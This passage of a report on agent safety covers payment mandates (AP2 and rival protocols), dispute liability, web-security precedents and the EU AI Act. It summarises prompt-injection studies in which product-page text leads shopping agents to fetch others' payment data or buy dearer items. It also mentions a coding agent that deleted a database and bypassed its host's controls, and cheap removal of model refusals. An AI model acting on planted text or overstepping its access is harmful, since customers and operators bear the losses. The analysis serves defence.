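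Card payments are unusually easy to undo. A US bank that wants up to 45 days to investigate a disputed debit payment must usually give the customer provisional credit first, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers* explains, so she has her money back while the companies work out who should bear the loss. Railway's 48-hour undo similarly lets customers recover a deleted database. But when an agent sends a confidential file to a stranger, no one can reverse the disclosure. A court or insurer can still compensate the victim afterwards, but for harms like this, stopping the action matters more than allocating the loss.

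Agents raise another difficulty even for ordinary purchases, because card rules mainly protect people from thieves. If an assistant orders forty boxes of paper instead of four, the card is genuine and its owner gave the assistant access to it. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, a credit-card holder who lets somebody use the card is liable when that person exceeds the authority given, until she tells the issuer that the permission has ended. The interpretation uses the example of a family member or coworker, and it isn't settled whether software counts. If it does, the $50 cap on liability won't protect a customer whose agent makes a mistake. A chip wouldn't help her, since it shows only that the card is real. The European requirement to approve a specific amount and payee would help, provided she reads the message herself and the agent can't answer it for her.

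## Payment protocols for agents

A card's chip can't show what its owner wanted to buy, so several companies have designed protocols that give shops and banks a signed record of what a customer allowed her agent to do. Google announced one of them, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. More than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, supported the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

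Version 0.2 followed in April 2026 and added purchases that an agent makes while the customer is away. Google has since given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. The alliance says members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments working group. Despite this support, AP2 has seen little use so far. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test and had to build their own.

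### A pair of running shoes for up to $120

AP2 calls each permission a mandate, which is a signed digital record. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the company that releases the means of payment, such as a digital wallet. (Version 0.1 had three mandates, called intent, cart and payment, and many descriptions still use those names.)

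Suppose a customer asks her agent for a pair of running shoes for up to $120, then goes to bed. Under the rules in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the purchase would go as follows:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates, which set limits but don't yet name a final purchase. The checkout mandate lists acceptable shoes by product number, and can list acceptable shops. The payment mandate caps the price at $120. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
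2. A screen that no AI model controls, called the trusted surface, shows the customer both mandates. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs them.
3. The agent finds a listed pair for $110. The merchant signs the basket, including the price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for this basket. Each contains a hash, a short code computed from the merchant's signed basket, so nobody can later swap in a different basket.
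5. The credential provider checks the signatures and compares $110 with the cap. It then releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The merchant checks that the shoes are on the list. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket and takes the money. Both return signed receipts.

| Signature | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's, on the open mandates | She approved these limits | That she understood them |
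| Merchant's, on the basket | The merchant offered these goods at this price | That the product description was honest |
| Agent's, on the closed mandates | The approved agent chose this basket | Why it chose it |
| Merchant's and processor's, on the receipts | Each of them accepted or refused | That the customer got what she wanted |

AP2 also lets the company behind the agent provide the first signature for the customer after she approves on the company's screen. This is simpler because she doesn't need a digital credential from her bank or wallet. But the merchant and the credential provider then have to trust the company whose agent may have made the mistake.

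If the basket came to $150, the credential provider would have to refuse it, and any card network involved in the payment would have to make the same check. The merchant might not notice the problem, because AP2's standard limits for checkout mandates cover shops and items but not prices. The credential provider is a real enforcement point because AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary software, not a language model, to make these checks. Even an agent fully controlled by an attacker therefore can't use persuasive text to get around the cap.

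The cap has weaknesses. AP2's documentation defines it as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition reads "100.50". If one company writes 12000 to mean $120 and another reads it as dollars, the second will treat the customer as having approved $12,000 for the shoes. The agent might also try to use the same mandate twice and buy two pairs for $110 each. AP2 forbids this but relies mainly on the agent's own software to prevent it. Credential providers, networks and processors "may" reject the second purchase, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If one company runs the agent, the approval screen and the wallet, nobody independent checks the cap.

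A wrong pair of shoes is harder to catch than a wrong price. The merchant must refuse the order if the agent picks a pair that isn't on the list of approved items, but the agent wrote that list by interpreting a request in ordinary language. If it listed trail shoes by mistake and the customer approved them without looking closely, the order would pass every check. The list is also optional, and without one the merchant has no limit on items to check. If the wrong shoes arrive, the customer's best remedy may be to return them. The sample basket in AP2's documentation, a $199 pair of trainers, comes with 30-day returns.

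Even so, AP2 partly solves the Lisbon hotel's problem, because it passes part of what the customer wanted to the parties who can refuse the transaction. AP2's designers suggest that the same method could work outside payments. Railway, for instance, could refuse to delete a volume without a signed mandate that names it, and the PocketOS agent would not have had one.

### When a product page misleads the agent

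AP2's designers assume that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treat every agent as a potential attacker. They rely on the limits in the mandates to contain the damage if a merchant's text misleads the agent, rather than trying to prevent the agent from being misled.

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested how much a dishonest merchant could do by changing product descriptions. They used the Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents run by default. Text on a product page got the agent to fetch another user's payment details in 90% of attempts. In a second test, 56% of attempts got it to fill a basket that didn't match what the user had seen. In a third, the page contained no instruction, only a claim about stock or about how one product related to another, and the agent switched from the cheaper item to a more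 expensive one 73.3% of the time.

The third result is the most troubling for AP2, because the basket matches the listing and nothing looks forged. Training a model to ignore planted instructions doesn't obviously help either, since a shopping agent has to consider product facts. All seventeen Google models tested were vulnerable to some degree. But the attack succeeded only 1.2% of the time against one of the two models from other companies, so resistance seems possible. Louck and colleagues point out that a buyer currently has no way to specify or verify that resistance.

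They also propose a defence that compares each basket with the listing the agent saw and does not let the agent handle the user's identity. It blocked the first two attacks without false alarms. For the third, it can only ask the user to confirm spending that she has not approved.

With a $120 cap, the harm to each customer is small. If the agent would otherwise have found suitable shoes for $90, a customer loses at most $30. But a merchant that did this to 10,000 customers could take up to $300,000, and few of those customers would notice or bother to complain.

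The cap can also come from the merchant. Aviv and colleagues built a scenario in which a customer wants a camera for no more than $50. The merchant's terms say the purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and the agent accepts this explanation because one of its rules was badly revised. The agent asks for an $80 limit, and the customer approves it because nothing warns her. The merchant then charges $80, and all the signatures are valid. The researchers recommend that the approval screen show the exact maximum and reject any amount above what the customer first asked for.

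Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight as high in at least one type of deployment. Seven of the 48 concern accountability. For example, a marketplace can sign as the merchant, leaving the seller who set the terms out of the record.

Other researchers found ordinary software faults. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports 14 vulnerabilities in the sample code for version 0.2.0 and traces three of them to gaps in the specification. These faults matter even though sample code isn't a finished product and its maintainers can fix it, because developers copy samples, as they copied the launch code in the MCP libraries. Of AP2's two sample shopping agents, the one for purchases with the customer present sets no limits in its mandates, according to Louck and colleagues. The customer approves the final basket in that mode, which makes the missing limits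 less serious.

AP2's documentation makes its strongest claim for the mandates when it says that anchoring a purchase to signed proof of intent addresses the risk of agents that "hallucinate". The mandates do address a hallucinated price above the cap, but not a hallucinated product that ends up on the approved list. Debi and colleagues, in *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), had already noted the same limit in version 0.1, which gave strong guarantees about what an agent executes but didn't constrain how it decides. Shlomit Wagman of the Harvard Kennedy School likewise distinguishes authorizing an agent to spend from authorizing it to judge in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026).

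### How the other protocols differ

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 with more than ten partners. It builds on signed web requests and mainly helps a shop tell an approved agent from an unknown bot. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes three signed parts of the protocol. One shows that Visa's network has approved the agent, one links the agent to a customer the shop may already know, and one protects the payment details from tampering.

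Mastercard's Agent Pay gives agents special tokens in place of card numbers. Mastercard also developed Verifiable Intent with Google, which creates a tamper-proof record of what the customer approved and works alongside AP2. Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance. Louck and colleagues classify it as evidence for disputes, since it can't stop a bad purchase from going through. Mastercard itself warns in its research that credentials can be valid but "misaligned with intent".

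The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, takes a narrower approach. Its payment token works only for one merchant and one basket total, and the AI model never sees the card number. A token for the $110 shoes couldn't pay for a $150 basket. But the token by itself doesn't show that the customer set a limit of $120 or wanted running shoes.

| Protocol | Who maintains it | Who verifies the agent | Who holds the payment credential | Who keeps the evidence |
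|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | FIDO Alliance | Merchant and credential provider check its key against the mandate | Credential provider | Merchant has the checkout mandate; credential provider, network and processor have the payment mandate |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Merchant, relying on Visa's approval | Card network and bank, behind a token | Merchant |
| Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | Mastercard; FIDO Alliance for Verifiable Intent | Mastercard | Card network and bank, behind a token | The parties to the payment share a signed record |
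| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | Merchant, which connects to the assistant directly | Payment processor | Merchant and processor, in their usual records |

Agents have begun making real purchases on a small scale. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that in March 2026 Mastercard and the bank Santander completed what they called Europe's first live agent payment within a regulated bank. In July, Visa (2026) announced live purchases at participating European merchants. TinyFish, a company that makes web agents, counts over 30 card issuers but only four merchants in what appears to be the same programme. Mastercard found that over two thirds of consumers don't yet trust agents of this kind, and Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, reports that shoppers still want to make the final click.

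### Who pays under the card networks' rules

Card rules distinguish payments the customer starts from those a merchant starts with permission the customer gave earlier, such as subscription charges. An agent's purchase fits neither category well, because the customer isn't at the checkout and may never have dealt with the merchant the agent chose. FBT Gibbons adds that the bank's usual 3-D Secure check often fails, because the bank detects a computer in a data centre and sends a one-time code that the agent can't receive.

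Visa has started to write rules for payments made by agents. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates the framework to 18 April 2026. According to TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, the rules require defined payment instructions, a customer identity check, the cardholder's acknowledgment of responsibility, and order confirmations kept for 120 days. Mastercard's public processing rules didn't mention agents when FBT Gibbons reviewed them.

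According to TinyFish, neither network's public dispute guides include a reason code for an agent's mistake or a place to attach a mandate. AP2 leaves these matters to the networks, since its specification doesn't cover how to resolve disputes, how long to keep mandates or how to retrieve them. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that panellists at a banking conference in November discussed how, as a result, a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. AP2 keeps the two mandates apart to protect privacy, so the bank can't see the shoe list unless the merchant or the agent supplies it.

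If a customer says she never authorised a payment, the ordinary chargeback process applies, and the merchant usually loses unless it can prove proper authorisation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). Merchants therefore have good reason to want mandates. The Universal Commerce Protocol is a shopping standard that AP2 plugs into, and its *AP2 Mandates* describes the checkout mandate as a proof that "protects business".

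A bank or network may treat a valid mandate as enough to settle a dispute, as British banks once treated a correct PIN. A mandate is better evidence than a PIN because it shows the limits the customer approved, not just that somebody knew a secret. But if the bank or network sides with the merchant whenever the mandate is valid, the customer will pay for her agent's mistakes.

No public Visa or Mastercard rule appears to make the agent's provider pay. Some merchants can arrange this by contract, but only large ones are likely to have the leverage to negotiate it, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). FBT Gibbons advises banks to demand similar protection, including audit rights, from the AI companies they work with.

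### Whether the purchase was "unauthorised"

For debit cards, US law defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer makes without actual authority. FBT Gibbons gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. The purchase probably counts as authorised, because the consumer gave the agent access to her account. She would then lose the protection she has against thieves. By the same reasoning, a $150 payment for the shoes might count as authorised even if the credential provider was wrong to let it through. The consumer could still complain that the provider had skipped a required check.

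Deceiving the agent doesn't obviously change this, because an agent misled by a product page still had permission to shop. But if a thief uses the deception to steal the card details and make his own payments, the case for calling those payments unauthorised is much stronger, since nobody gave him any authority.

Under US rules, credit-card customers can also dispute goods that they didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. Goodwin warns that customers who simply dislike the agent's choice will be tempted to claim one of these grounds, and that merchants will bear the loss in practice. The merchant's signed basket gives both sides evidence of what was ordered. A customer who receives sandals should win if the basket lists running shoes, but she has a weak case if it lists trail shoes and trail shoes arrive.

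European law puts more of the burden on banks. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the customer consented in the form she agreed with her bank or other payment provider. The provider has to prove that she consented, and a record that somebody used the card correctly isn't necessarily enough. A payment above a signed $120 cap therefore looks unauthorised, and the customer could expect a prompt refund. For a payment within the cap, the signed mandate would probably count as consent if the provider had agreed to accept mandates. An open mandate names only a maximum, so it's less clear whether it satisfies the EU requirement to approve a specific amount.

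PSD2 also lets customers reclaim some authorised card payments if they hadn't approved an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably expect. A customer who signed a $120 limit would struggle to argue that a $118 charge was unexpectedly high. But EU consumer law lets people return most goods they buy online within 14 days without giving a reason. If an agent buys the wrong shoes, that right is more useful to the customer than disputing consent.

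| What goes wrong | What the mandates show | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Credential provider allows a $150 payment | The payment exceeded the cap | Strong refund claim in the EU, weaker under US debit rules |
| Merchant sends different shoes | The delivery doesn't match the signed basket | Merchant refunds |
| Agent lists the wrong model and the customer approves it | Everything matches | Customer depends on her right to return them |
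| A false product claim leads the agent to a dearer pair | Everything matches | Customer has to show that the claim was false |

All this assumes the agent pays by card or from a bank account. AP2 also works with x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. These payments settle immediately, and FBT Gibbons notes that customers have no right to a chargeback. A customer could therefore use the mandates to prove what went wrong without anyone being required to return the money.

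Regulators have mostly described these gaps so far. In the US, the CFPB began reconsidering in August 2025 who may access a consumer's financial data as her representative, and whether that representative should owe her a duty of loyalty. FBT Gibbons thinks this will affect which AI companies can run shopping agents but won't settle who pays for a mistaken purchase. In Britain, Bank of England staff asked in May 2026 whether a central authority should require agents to have a verified identity or leave this to the card networks, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026).

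The Paypers reports that American Express has committed to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network. The rules don't require this, and how much it covers depends largely on what counts as "erroneous". But customers don't have to prove that somebody deceived their agent, and the commitment gives American Express a financial reason to turn away agents that are easy to deceive. Visa and Mastercard could create the same incentive by charging such losses to the agent's provider, which chooses the model and drafts the mandates.

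## Web security: what browsers, sites and certificate authorities took on

Card networks improved security by changing who paid for fraud. The web has no contracts that bind every site, but browser makers can decide what their browsers accept, and a site that doesn't comply may lose its visitors. The NSA compared MCP with early web protocols because both left many decisions to implementers. Browser makers later took over some of those decisions from websites but had to leave others to each site.

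### Why encryption took twenty years

When a browser loads a page over plain HTTP, anyone on the network between it and the site can read or change the page. HTTPS encrypts the connection and checks that the browser has reached the right site. Netscape introduced it in the mid-1990s, mainly for payments and passwords. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that 55–70% of page loads still used plain HTTP two decades later.

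Site owners paid for encryption, while much of the benefit went to visitors. Aertsen (2016) blames the delay in adopting HTTPS on technical complexity and adverse economic incentives in *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?* To use HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, a signed file that links its name to its encryption key. In 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for one. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install it, and a 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured.

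Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates free and automatic. A program on the site's server asks for a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a random value. The program publishes a response at an agreed address on the site to show that it controls the site, and Let's Encrypt then issues the certificate. Certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage operators to automate renewal. Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates by January 2019, and had 13 full-time staff that May.

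Browser makers meanwhile gave site owners a reason to use them. In January 2017 Chrome began to mark HTTP pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "Not secure", and in July 2018 it extended the label to all HTTP pages. The table combines Google's figures from 2018 with figures from Aas and colleagues and from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). The ranges reflect differences between operating systems.

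| Date | Chrome page loads over HTTPS | What happened around then |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 30–45% | Let's Encrypt opens |
| February 2018 | Over 68% on Windows and Android, over 78% on Mac and ChromeOS | Google announces the label for all HTTP pages |
| 2019 | 72–95% | The label has applied to all HTTP pages for about a year |
| About 2020 | 95–99% | Growth largely stops |
| 2025, public sites only | 97–99% | Google announces a stronger warning |

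Much of the growth came before the 2018 label, although site owners had known for more than a year that it was coming. The effect of free certificates is also hard to isolate. Aas and colleagues found that more than a third of the million most popular sites used Let's Encrypt, but it ranked only fourth by connections from test versions of Firefox. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (2018) explains that most page visits were encrypted because a minority of popular sites supported HTTPS. Let's Encrypt therefore probably helped small sites more than the page-load figures suggest.

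Google's search engine had also slightly favoured HTTPS sites since 2014. A White House policy pushed US government sites to adopt HTTPS so quickly that they overtook the private sector, according to 18F's *tracking the us governments progress on moving https* (2017). Free certificates and warnings probably worked best together, because warnings alone would have penalised small sites for not buying an expensive certificate, while free certificates alone would have appealed mostly to owners who already cared about security.

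The label was also fairly weak. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) points out that people overlook it, and that it appears only after the browser has exposed their data. Since October 2026 Chrome has shown all users a warning and asked for permission before it opens a public site without HTTPS. This would hardly have been practical in 2015, when the warning would have appeared on most pages. In a trial before the change, the median user saw less than one warning a week.

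Chrome doesn't apply the new default to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Many networks use the same private addresses, so no certificate authority can verify who owns one. Google strengthened the default only where sites could easily comply.

### What a certificate authority vouches for

A certificate authority is an organisation that browsers trust to issue certificates. For the most common type of certificate, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the site's name, so a fraudster who registers a name that looks like a bank's can get a valid certificate for it. Authorities also sell certificates for which they check business documents, but Aas and colleagues cite research showing that users don't notice the difference.

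Any trusted authority can issue a certificate for almost any site, so one careless authority can endanger sites that have never dealt with it. This happened in 2011, when a hacker broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and began issuing rogue certificates on 10 July. One, for google.com, let attackers intercept Google users' connections in Iran. The official investigation, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), found 531 rogue certificates and 298,140 affected internet addresses, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*.

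DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and cancelled some certificates, but didn't warn the public or browser makers. The attack became public in late August, when a user in Iran asked about a warning from Chrome. Chrome showed the warning because Google had given it a list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. Few other sites had such protection.

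Nobody could compile a complete list of the rogue certificates, so browser makers had to block all of DigiNotar's certificates, as De Tomas Colatin explains in *DigiNotar (2011)*. The block included the legitimate certificates on Dutch government sites. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

### Public logs and the power to remove an authority

Certificate Transparency addresses the lack of a public list of issued certificates. An authority submits each certificate to public logs, which anyone can search and whose operators can't delete an entry without detection. Each log returns a signed timestamp, and Chrome has required these timestamps for certificates issued since the end of April 2018. Site owners can watch the logs for certificates in their name that they never requested. *Mission Accomplished?* (Amann, Gasser and colleagues, 2017) describes the purpose as making the system of authorities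 auditable. The logs make it hard to keep a bad certificate secret, but they don't prevent an authority from issuing one.

Browser makers enforce the rules by removing certificate authorities from the list their browsers trust. Google (2015) reported that the Chinese authority CNNIC had delegated its power to an organisation that was "not fit to hold it", and Chrome then stopped trusting CNNIC. In 2018, browser makers began phasing out trust even in Symantec, one of the largest authorities, after repeated failures.

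In the most recent case, a researcher called Wayne reported on 17 October 2026 that eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, had generated the private keys of eight subordinate authorities with almost no randomness. According to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), anyone could have used this flaw to impersonate any website. As proof, Wayne signed a message with all eight keys. Chrome and Firefox blocked the keys the same day, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. Chrome's block took effect without users having to restart their browsers.

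eMudhra replied that it had revoked the affected authorities within 14 hours, that they had issued no certificates to websites and that nobody had broken into its systems. This doesn't fully answer the concern, because a person who worked out a key could forge certificates without touching eMudhra's systems. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* explains that Chrome removed one of eMudhra's two root certificates, on which trust in its other certificates depends, and asked how the company handled its keys. The answers didn't convince the Chrome team. Chrome therefore rejects certificates under the second root if their first log timestamp is later than 16 November.

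Certificates with earlier timestamps still work, so most of eMudhra's customers have time to find another supplier. The logs made this gentler penalty practical because an authority that puts a false date on its own certificate still can't easily backdate a timestamp from somebody else's log.

eMudhra lost much more than its website certificate business was worth to it. That business brought in about 1% of its revenue, according to IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026). eMudhra (2026) announced on 22 October that it would leave the business, and its shares fell 20%, according to Malik's *eMudhra to exit SSL/TLS certification business following security vulnerability, shares plummet* (2026). Others were affected too, and Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the public record of the case, links to complaints that Firefox would no longer load two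 Indian government sites.

One weakness of the system that matters for agents is that publishing information doesn't mean anybody will check it. The certificates had been public for about 18 months before the discovery, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*.

The second is that browser makers protect only their own users. Jackson's *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) explains that many other programs never check for revoked certificates and needed a software update. On 20 October the update for Node.js, which runs many web services and developer tools, was still pending. Macs' built-in copy of curl, a command-line program for sending web requests, also lacked protection. Many agents reach services through this kind of software rather than a browser.

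### Forged requests and the change to cookies

Cross-site request forgery is the web's version of Hardy's confused deputy. The browser plays the compiler's part, since it carries the user's authority and also acts on instructions from any page she opens. On a hotel site with no protection, an attack would work like this:

1. The traveller logs in to the hotel's site, and her browser stores the hotel's cookie.
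2. Without logging out, she opens a page of travel tips. The page contains a hidden form, addressed to the hotel, that says "cancel all my bookings", and a script submits it.
3. Her browser sends the form to the hotel and attaches the hotel's cookie.
4. The hotel receives a valid cookie with a well-formed request, and cancels the bookings.

The attack works without the travel page's author ever seeing the cookie. In 2008 William Zeller and Edward Felten of Princeton showed that an attacker could use this method to move money out of ING Direct bank accounts.

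For years each site had to protect itself, usually by putting a secret random number in every form and refusing any submission without it. Another site can't read the number, so it can't forge a valid submission. But if a developer forgot the check on one form, that form was open to attack.

Web frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build sites, solved much of this by adding the check automatically. By 2017 OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks web security risks, had dropped forged requests from its top ten because it found them in only about 5% of applications. This is some evidence that MCP's official libraries, which play a similar role, should have safe defaults.

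Browsers then added a more general protection. A site can label a cookie "SameSite", which tells the browser not to send it with requests that come from other sites. Chrome supported the label from 2016, but sites had to opt in. In February 2020 Chrome began applying a mild version of the rule, called Lax, to unlabelled cookies. Under Lax, the browser doesn't send the hotel's cookie with a form submitted from another site, but it does send the cookie when the traveller follows an ordinary link to the hotel, so she stays logged in. Sites that needed the old behaviour, such as some embedded payment pages, had to request it.

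The change could break existing sites. Google paused it in April 2020 to avoid disrupting essential services early in the pandemic, and resumed it in July. Mozilla tried the same default in Firefox and withdrew it after some sites stopped working. Lax also doesn't protect a site that cancels a booking when somebody follows a link. Careful sites therefore still use the secret number, but a site whose developer has never heard of the attack now has some protection in Chrome.

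### Content Security Policy, which sites have to write themselves

Another attack places a malicious script in the site's own pages, for example through a hotel review that the site displays without removing the code. The browser then runs the script as if the site had written it. Content Security Policy lets a site send the browser a list of the scripts it allows, or the sources they may come from, and the browser blocks the rest. Sites have to opt in and write the list.

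Most sites that used Content Security Policy (CSP) to list which scripts a browser could run wrote lists that didn't work. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Lukas Weichselbaum and three colleagues at Google examined policies on about 1.7 million hosts and found that 99.34% got no protection against malicious scripts. Many policies allowed any script written directly into the page, including one added by an attacker. Others trusted large domains that also hosted files an attacker could misuse. Of the 15 domains that sites most often trusted for scripts, 14 had such files.

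Adoption has grown slowly. HTTP Archive's *Web Almanac* found a policy on about 19% of sites in 2024. Around nine in ten of the policies that restricted scripts still included the setting that allows scripts written into the page. (Browsers ignore that setting if the policy also uses one-time codes to mark approved scripts, as Weichselbaum and colleagues recommend, but only a minority did.)

Browser makers couldn't solve this with a strict default, because only a site's developers know which scripts it needs. A strict policy on every site would have broken much of the web. With cookies, the browser could already identify which site a request came from, and most sites could accept the same rule. The dispute over MCP's launch commands involves the same difference, since a library has no way to determine which commands a developer considers legitimate.

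Chrome once tried to recognise malicious scripts without the site's help. Its XSS Auditor, introduced in 2010, looked for scripts on a page that also appeared in the request for that page. Attackers found ways around it, and it sometimes interfered with harmless pages or created new leaks. Google removed it in 2019. Malicious instructions in the text an agent reads are harder for software to recognise, because ordinary language has no fixed syntax to check.

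### Who could play the browser's part for agents

A few browser makers controlled how billions of people reached the web, so sites had to meet their requirements. These companies also had some reason to use this power well, since users who disliked a browser could install another for free.

In agent systems, the makers of host applications have the role closest to that of browser makers. A host such as Claude Code or Cursor connects to many servers on the user's behalf, and its maker can change a default for all its users in one update. Hosts could copy some browser rules quite directly, for example by accepting only local servers whose releases appear in a public log. If a release began copying users' email to attackers, as the unofficial Postmark server did, hosts could block it for everyone within a day. But somebody would have to inspect the releases, and a remote server can change its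 code without publishing anything.

A rule like SameSite would be much harder to copy. A browser tracks where each request came from, so it can identify the page that sent the hidden form. A host usually can't trace a cancellation to the part of the model's input that caused it. CaMeL can, but it completes fewer tasks and uses more computing.

Agents that use a browser can get around the existing protection. Suppose a planted instruction causes the traveller's agent to open the hotel's site and click "cancel". The request comes from the hotel's own page, with the right cookie and the secret number from the form, so the hotel cancels the booking even though SameSite and the form check both work as designed.

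Hosts also have less control over what an agent does than browsers have over a web page. A page's code has to send its requests through the browser, but a coding agent can often bypass the host's MCP servers by running its own commands, as the PocketOS agent did.

Competition may not push hosts towards safety either. HTTPS mostly protects the person who chose the browser, but an agent's mistakes often harm people who never chose the host. Strict hosts also risk losing users to more permissive ones. Browser makers had a milder form of this problem. They reduced it by waiting until few sites would fail a new rule and, for certificates, by acting at about the same time. A shared deadline could help hosts in the same way.

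Model providers have wide reach too, since one provider serves many hosts. A provider could make safe defaults a condition of using its model and cut off hosts that ignore them, much as browser makers remove certificate authorities. But it would struggle to check compliance, because it sees the text a host sends and not how the host stores tokens or handles approvals. A host could also switch to an open-weight model. Gateways can enforce rules on tool calls more firmly than providers can, but each deployer has to install one, so the least careful deployers will probably go without, as the least careful sites did with Content Security Policy.

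Giving hosts as much power as browsers have would also concentrate that power in a few companies with interests of their own. Google runs a certificate authority and also decides which authorities its browser trusts. When it planned to remove third-party cookies, which advertisers use to follow people between sites, Britain's competition regulator intervened because the change could have favoured Google's own advertising business. Google later dropped the plan. Anthropic and OpenAI each own a major host, and could likewise refuse a rival's tools and cite security as the reason.

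Even well-meant decisions by browser makers can create work for sites that have no vote in them. On 3 December 2026, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome intends to stop trusting certificate authorities' keys of a common type, called P-256, on 15 March 2027. It cites "increased urgency" in moving the web to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Affected sites have just over three months to replace their certificates, or Chrome will show visitors a full-page warning.

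Browser makers at least explain many of these decisions in public. Mozilla's eMudhra case is open to anyone, and eMudhra had a chance to answer questions there. Hosts that start refusing servers should be similarly open, publish their rules and let a server's developer appeal.

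## Whom the law holds responsible

Browser makers could stop trusting eMudhra, but that wouldn't compensate anyone it had harmed. Compensation usually depends on the law, which can also make companies take precautions they would otherwise skip. The European Union's AI Act sets duties that apply before anything goes wrong, and a new EU directive on defective products determines who pays for some kinds of harm afterwards. US law relies much more on contracts and lawsuits.

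### How the AI Act divides the work

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task, and is itself an AI system. The Act's rules for models and its rules for systems therefore both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

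Whatever its customers build, a model's maker must document the model and give them the information they need. If the model poses systemic risks, which the European Commission says include loss of control over the model, the maker must also assess and reduce those risks. A model's autonomy and use of tools can count toward classifying it as posing systemic risks.

The provider of an AI system is the company that develops it and offers it under its own name. For an agent, this is usually the maker of the host application. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, but the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* excludes personal, non-professional use. A travel agency that uses a booking agent is therefore a deployer, but a traveller who uses one to cancel her own hotel booking is not.

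The duties the Act places on system providers and deployers depend mostly on the agent's purpose. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, from AAIF, the foundation that governs MCP, gives the example of an agent that summarises documents. Few duties may apply to that agent, but it may become a high-risk system if a company connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage risks and build in automatic logs, and the deployer must generally keep those logs for at least six months.

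The high-risk uses include hiring, education and access to essential services. Neither the PocketOS coding agent nor a travel assistant fits any of them. An agent isn't high-risk under the Act just because it can delete a company's database.

| Party | Usual role under the AI Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model's maker | Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation; risk reduction if the model poses systemic risks |
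| Host's maker | Provider of an AI system | Tell people they are dealing with AI; much more if the use is high-risk |
| Firm using the agent | Deployer | Oversight and logs if the use is high-risk |
| Private user | None | None |
| Operator of a tool server | None, or supplier to a high-risk system | Written agreement with that system's provider, unless the tool is open source |
| Protocol's maintainers | None | None |
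| Cloud host, shop or hotel | None, unless it provides or deploys AI itself | None for simply carrying out requests |

A firm further down the chain can take over a provider's duties. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, this happens when the firm puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate with the new one, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

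The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that modifies a model becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor measure of danger, because removing most of the refusals from Llama 2-Chat 70B took far less than a third of its training compute.

### What applies now and what waits

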